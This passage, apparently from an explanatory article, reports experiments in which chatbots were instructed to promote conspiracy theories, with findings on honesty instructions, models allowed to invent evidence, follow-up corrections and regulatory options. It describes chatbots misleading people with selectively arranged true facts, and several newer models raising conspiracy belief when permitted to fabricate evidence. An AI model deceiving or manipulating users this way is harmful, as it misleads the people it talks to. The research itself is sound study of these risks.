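The instruction cut the chatbot's ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and had no clear effect on its ability to argue against them. Each row comes from a separate experiment with new participants, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the samples. Those differences probably explain little of it, because arguing against the conspiracy worked about as well in all three experiments.

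Part of the drop came from the chatbot not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote the conspiracy, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory by laying out accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did promote the conspiracy, it was still 64% as effective as the standard version. Most of its claims were true, but it could suggest a false conclusion by leaving out context or putting facts side by side, which checking claims one at a time wouldn't catch.

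An instruction also protects people only if the company running the chatbot wants to include it. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions from customers, but most of the models tested in early 2026 did not resist them.

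Corrections worked well too. After people talked with the model whose safeguards had been removed, a second chatbot told them that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and depended on somebody knowing which claims were false, and a real manipulator would provide neither a prompt correction nor that information.

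Truthfulness rules and corrections work without anyone knowing whether a chatbot tailored its messages. So do rules that hold a company responsible for harmful outcomes. Labels on tailored messages, off switches for tailoring and bans on using particular traits depend on knowing how the system chooses what to say. A regulator without inside access would therefore do better to start with false claims and harmful outcomes.

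But a truthfulness rule wouldn't protect the grieving man from an accurate, well-timed loan offer. A right to cancel would give him time to reconsider, whether or not the lender's chatbot had timed the offer to his grief. EU law already gives most consumer borrowers 14 days to cancel.
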